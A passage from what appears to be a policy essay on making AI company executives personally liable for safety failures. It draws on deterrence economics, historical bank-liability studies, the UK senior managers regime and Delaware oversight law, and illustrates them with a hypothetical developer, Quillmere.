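| The same ban, in only one of every ten company cases | €15 million | 1% | €150,000 | Release |

The fine uses the percentage of income that the PRA applied to Carlos Abarca at TSB before his discount. The estimated cost of the ban is probably too high, because it assumes that the head of product could find no other paid work for five years.

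Quillmere expects to make €140 million from the early release, so it could offset even the ban by adding €600,000 to the head of product's bonus. The head of product would then again prefer to release. Few people would accept a real chance of prison for a similar bonus.

Personal sanctions are therefore more useful when the company already wants to obey. Suppose better enforcement raised the chance of a company fine to 40%. The expected fine would be €240 million, so Quillmere would rather wait. But if the head of product would lose €1.5 million by being dismissed after a fine, their expected loss would be only €600,000, which is less than the bonus, so they would rather not wait. A personal fine of slightly more than €1 million, imposed whenever the Commission fined the company, would make waiting the better choice for them too. Quillmere would have no reason to compensate them for the fine,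 because it also prefers to wait.

Quillmere could also solve this problem itself by paying the bonus only after the chief risk officer had checked the safeguards. Economists' standard reply to Coffee is that a company facing a large enough penalty will discipline its own managers in ways like this.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, show where that reply fails. In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. A careless employee has a 4% chance of causing it, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Taking care is worthwhile because it costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm by $15,000.

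After an accident, the firm can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,300. Carelessness raises the risk of losing that pay by three percentage points, an expected cost of about $970, which is too little to make the employee take care. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000 that the firm could not collect itself, the expected cost of carelessness rises to about $4,000 and the employee takes care. The firm has to pay more to people who risk a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

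The gap is much larger at a frontier developer. A head of research might lose tens of millions of euros in pay and shares after a disaster that cost other people billions.

Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm pay for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful, and punish employees only if they fail to meet a standard of care. This gives employees a stronger incentive to be careful, because they face no punishment if they meet the standard. Britain's reasonable-steps test for senior managers works roughly this way.

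### Penalties that discourage companies from looking

A large penalty can also make a company less willing to investigate itself. Looking for wrongdoing may prevent some of it, but it also produces evidence against the company. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies how company liability affects monitoring, investigation and reporting.

Suppose a new monitoring team at Quillmere kept such good records that the chance of a fine for any breach rose from 10% to 30%. If the team prevented no breaches and the fine was €600 million, the expected fine per breach would rise from €60 million to €180 million. To remove this disincentive to monitor, the Commission would have to cut the fine to €200 million for a company that had monitored properly.

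Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties with reductions for companies that carry out such duties. The reduced penalty would still be substantial, so that the company bore the cost of the harm. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission take commitments under the Code into account, but it sets no fixed discount for finding and reporting a breach. Hamdani and Klement reach the related conclusion that penalties severe enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting firm, may discourage monitoring.

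Personal liability can have the same effect on an individual. A reasonable-steps standard makes it risky for Quillmere's risk officer to skip the malware test, but they might still prefer to hear the result by telephone rather than in writing.

### What the evidence measures

Some of the best evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from bank presidents in New England after the Civil War. When a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then owe depositors up to the same amount again. Presidents typically owned 10–20% of their bank's shares. States had begun to protect a married woman's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed. Two similar presidents could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

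In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared bank presidents with more and less personal liability between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose presidents had less liability made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to recognise losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed the Panic of 1873. These banks' ratio of loans and securities to capital was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU. The ratio also rose within a bank when a president with less liability replaced one with more. The researchers found no sign that greater liability slowed local factories' adoption of steam power, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

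This is good evidence of deterrence because it measures what the banks did. But the presidents owed the money whether or not they had been careless, and they were also large shareholders, so a ban on a salaried risk officer might work differently.

Two other American studies had similar findings. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* compared about 4,400 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, and found that extra liability reduced failures by 30%. That liability fell on owners, who did not necessarily manage the banks. Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026), in *Choosing To Fail*, studied California after the Panic of 1893, when presidents of state banks had unlimited liability. Presidents with more at stake were more likely to close their banks early and in an orderly way, but this also deepened the contraction of credit. An AI executive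 with a lot to lose might similarly withdraw a dangerous model sooner, but also withhold some safe ones.

A more recent study, Körner's *Board Accountability and Risk Taking in Banking* (2012), examines outside directors, who supervise a bank but do not manage it. The German state of Lower Saxony tightened the accountability and legal liability of its savings banks' outside directors. Körner compared these banks with others that the reform did not affect, and found that the Lower Saxony banks increased their capital and liquidity. Körner argues that lawsuits against outside directors are rare because the threat works. Rare lawsuits could also mean that nobody enforces the rules, but the change in the banks' capital supports Körner's reading. This result is the most relevant one to an AI developer's risk committee.

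The evidence is mixed. Degl’Innocenti, Fiordelisi and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation and Bank Risk*, found that laws in some American states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf led bank holding companies to reduce their exposure to extreme losses and improve the quality of their loans. This may be because shareholders often want banks to take risks, so managers become more cautious when shareholders have less power over them. If so, the effect of liability depends on who can enforce it, and a law that let only investors sue AI executives might do little for anyone else.

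Much of the research on workplace safety concerns inspections and fines on employers. It generally finds that inspections that end in penalties reduce injuries, which supports fining companies but does not show what prosecuting a manager would add. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) describes leading the introduction of Australian offences under which company officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. Slabe cites these offences as proof that such laws are possible, but gives no figures on whether deaths fell.

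### Paperwork and conduct under the British regime

The British senior managers regime is the closest model for Commitment 8, but the evidence about its effects is much weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The regulator, which supervises the firms it surveyed, advised caution about the results.

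Firms also reported changes such as better handovers, clearer board responsibilities and more training. These could well prevent mistakes, but they are changes in procedure, and a bank can improve its handover documents without lending more carefully.

Evidence on pay is less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents, but the Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had added to the effect of existing pay rules. In about four and a half years, the regulator received only 16 notices that firms had disciplined senior managers for breaking conduct rules.

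In an independent survey of bank employees, the share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This gives the optimists some support, but there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime, so other reforms may explain the rise. According to Mondaq, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff. In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) judged that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but fell short in practice.

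### Indemnities, scapegoats and other practical problems

A company can promise to pay an executive's legal costs and fines, and can buy insurance for much of the rest. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, insurers paid a $237.5 million settlement of shareholder claims against Boeing's directors. Legislators can restrict such arrangements. British rules, for example, bar a financial firm from paying a fine that the FCA imposes on an employee. Insurance also cannot protect an executive from a prison sentence or a ban. Wealthy executives have other ways to protect their money. According to VoxEU, Dick Fuld, the former head of Lehman Brothers, sold his wife a $13.5 million house in Florida for $100 in 2009.

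It is harder to prevent the scapegoating of safety staff who lacked the power to stop a release. When Britain introduced its accountability rules for bankers, some banks wanted to "juniorise" posts to keep people outside the rules, and regulators resisted, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*.

The best protection is to hold people liable only for what they had the power to control. Under the Code's presumption, a large signatory's heads of research and product own the risks, so a sanction for releasing a dangerous model should usually begin with them. The monitor should be liable only for their own checks and warnings. American law has a similar limit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for unsanitary warehouses, but allowed a defence for officers who were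 powerless to prevent the violation. Quillmere's risk officer could use such a defence if the chief executive had refused a written request to delay the release.

Good candidates may refuse a post that carries personal liability. Six months after the British regime began, banks reported less interest in senior roles, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). By 2020 most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the skills they needed. Some had trouble attracting people from information technology and digital services, partly because those skills were in high demand. AI developers recruit from the same market, so the general result offers them little reassurance. Hickman (2024) lists talent retention among the open questions.

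Pinsent Masons also reported that existing staff were acting more defensively. Some of this is useful, because a written warning that the malware safeguards had failed gives the next executive something to act on. But managers trying to protect themselves may write so many cautious memos that the important one is missed, or send sensitive questions to lawyers to keep the answers confidential. Regulators can reduce this problem by giving credit for stopping a release or asking for another test, and very little for the number of documents.

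The EU's most serious problem in sanctioning individuals is that most senior people at frontier developers work in the United States, where courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. The EU could instead ban a person from roles responsible for a model's risks and refuse to let Quillmere sell the model while that person held such a role. Quillmere would then have to remove them from the role or give up the EU market, although it could keep them as an adviser with much the same influence.

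### Delaware's duty of oversight

American executives already face some personal liability under company law. Delaware, where Alphabet, Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, requires directors and officers to oversee the company in good faith. If they don't, stockholders can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) lists Delaware law among the sources of legal exposure for organisations that govern AI badly.

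The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important information to them. Under later decisions, directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any such system or consciously ignore its reports. Stockholders must show bad faith, not just negligence, so most of these claims fail.

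*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholder suits against directors for failing to oversee risk can survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. A court could easily say the same of dangerous capabilities at a company whose main product is a frontier model. A board that had no way of learning about test results would have a weak defense.

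In January 2023, a Delaware court confirmed in a case involving McDonald's that officers also owe the duty. Stockholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information and report warning signs within their own area of responsibility, which for a chief executive is normally the whole company. Officers may also have to report a very serious danger outside their area. The court later dismissed the suit without finding the officer liable.

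A written allocation of AI risk could increase an officer's exposure under this ruling, mainly by removing doubt about their area of responsibility. Suppose Quillmere is a Delaware corporation and its head of product reads the malware finding, does nothing and releases the model. Without an allocation, they could argue that the finding was the risk officer's problem. If Quillmere's Framework assigns them the risk, they largely lose that argument, and stockholders could seek damages for the loss if the company is later fined.

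The allocation would not turn an honest mistake into bad faith. The head of product would probably not be liable if they never received the finding, or if they misjudged it after asking sensible questions. The allocation could also protect other officers by showing that malware safeguards were outside their area.

Delaware law also forbids directors and officers from knowingly breaking the law because they expect the profit to exceed the fine. A spreadsheet comparing €200 million with €60 million, as in the example that opened this section, would be strong evidence of disloyalty. But stockholders have little reason to sue if the violation turns out to be profitable, and a company can reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX, which owns xAI, did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

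### Proposals for AI executives

After the Hugging Face attack, legislators and scholars proposed several new penalties, mostly for companies. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would also punish individuals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate a ban on superintelligent AI or a pause on advanced development. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", the loss of their right to do business. Common Dreams reports that Casar compared the prison term to the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

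Prison makes more sense for that offence than for most failures of risk management. A company that expected to dominate the world economy by building superintelligence might not care about any fine, and its executives would know they were breaking a ban, unlike an executive who misjudged a malware test. The bill would therefore do little to enforce an ordinary assignment of responsibility unless someone also broke the ban or the pause.

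Slabe instead proposes a criminal offence for companies. A developer would be guilty if its AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the offence would change industry practice, and argues that a conviction also affects the careers and reputations of the company's officers. Prosecutors would not have to find one guilty person among hundreds. But the offence would not solve Coffee's problem of managers whose interests differ from the company's, since an executive may have collected the bonus and left before the trial.

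Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose civil liability on developers for catastrophic harm however careful they had been, because a single failure could cause more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. But Coffee's deterrence trap applies in the same situation. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would have little more reason to fear one that cost ten times as much. Strict liability therefore needs insurance requirements or rules that apply before release, and perhaps personal sanctions.

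Developers and some of their critics partly agree on company liability. When an Illinois bill proposed to limit developers' liability, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Executives can more easily support liability for their company than for themselves.

The best argument against punishing executives for neglect now is that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, a point Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes about negligence claims against companies. A company can treat an unpredictable fine as a cost of business, but an individual who might lose a career may avoid the post. The argument is much weaker against sanctions for lying to a regulator, destroying test results or defying an order to withdraw a model. Executives do not need an industry standard to know that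 these acts are wrong, so legislators could introduce personal penalties for such acts now and wait to penalise neglect until regulators have said which steps they expect.
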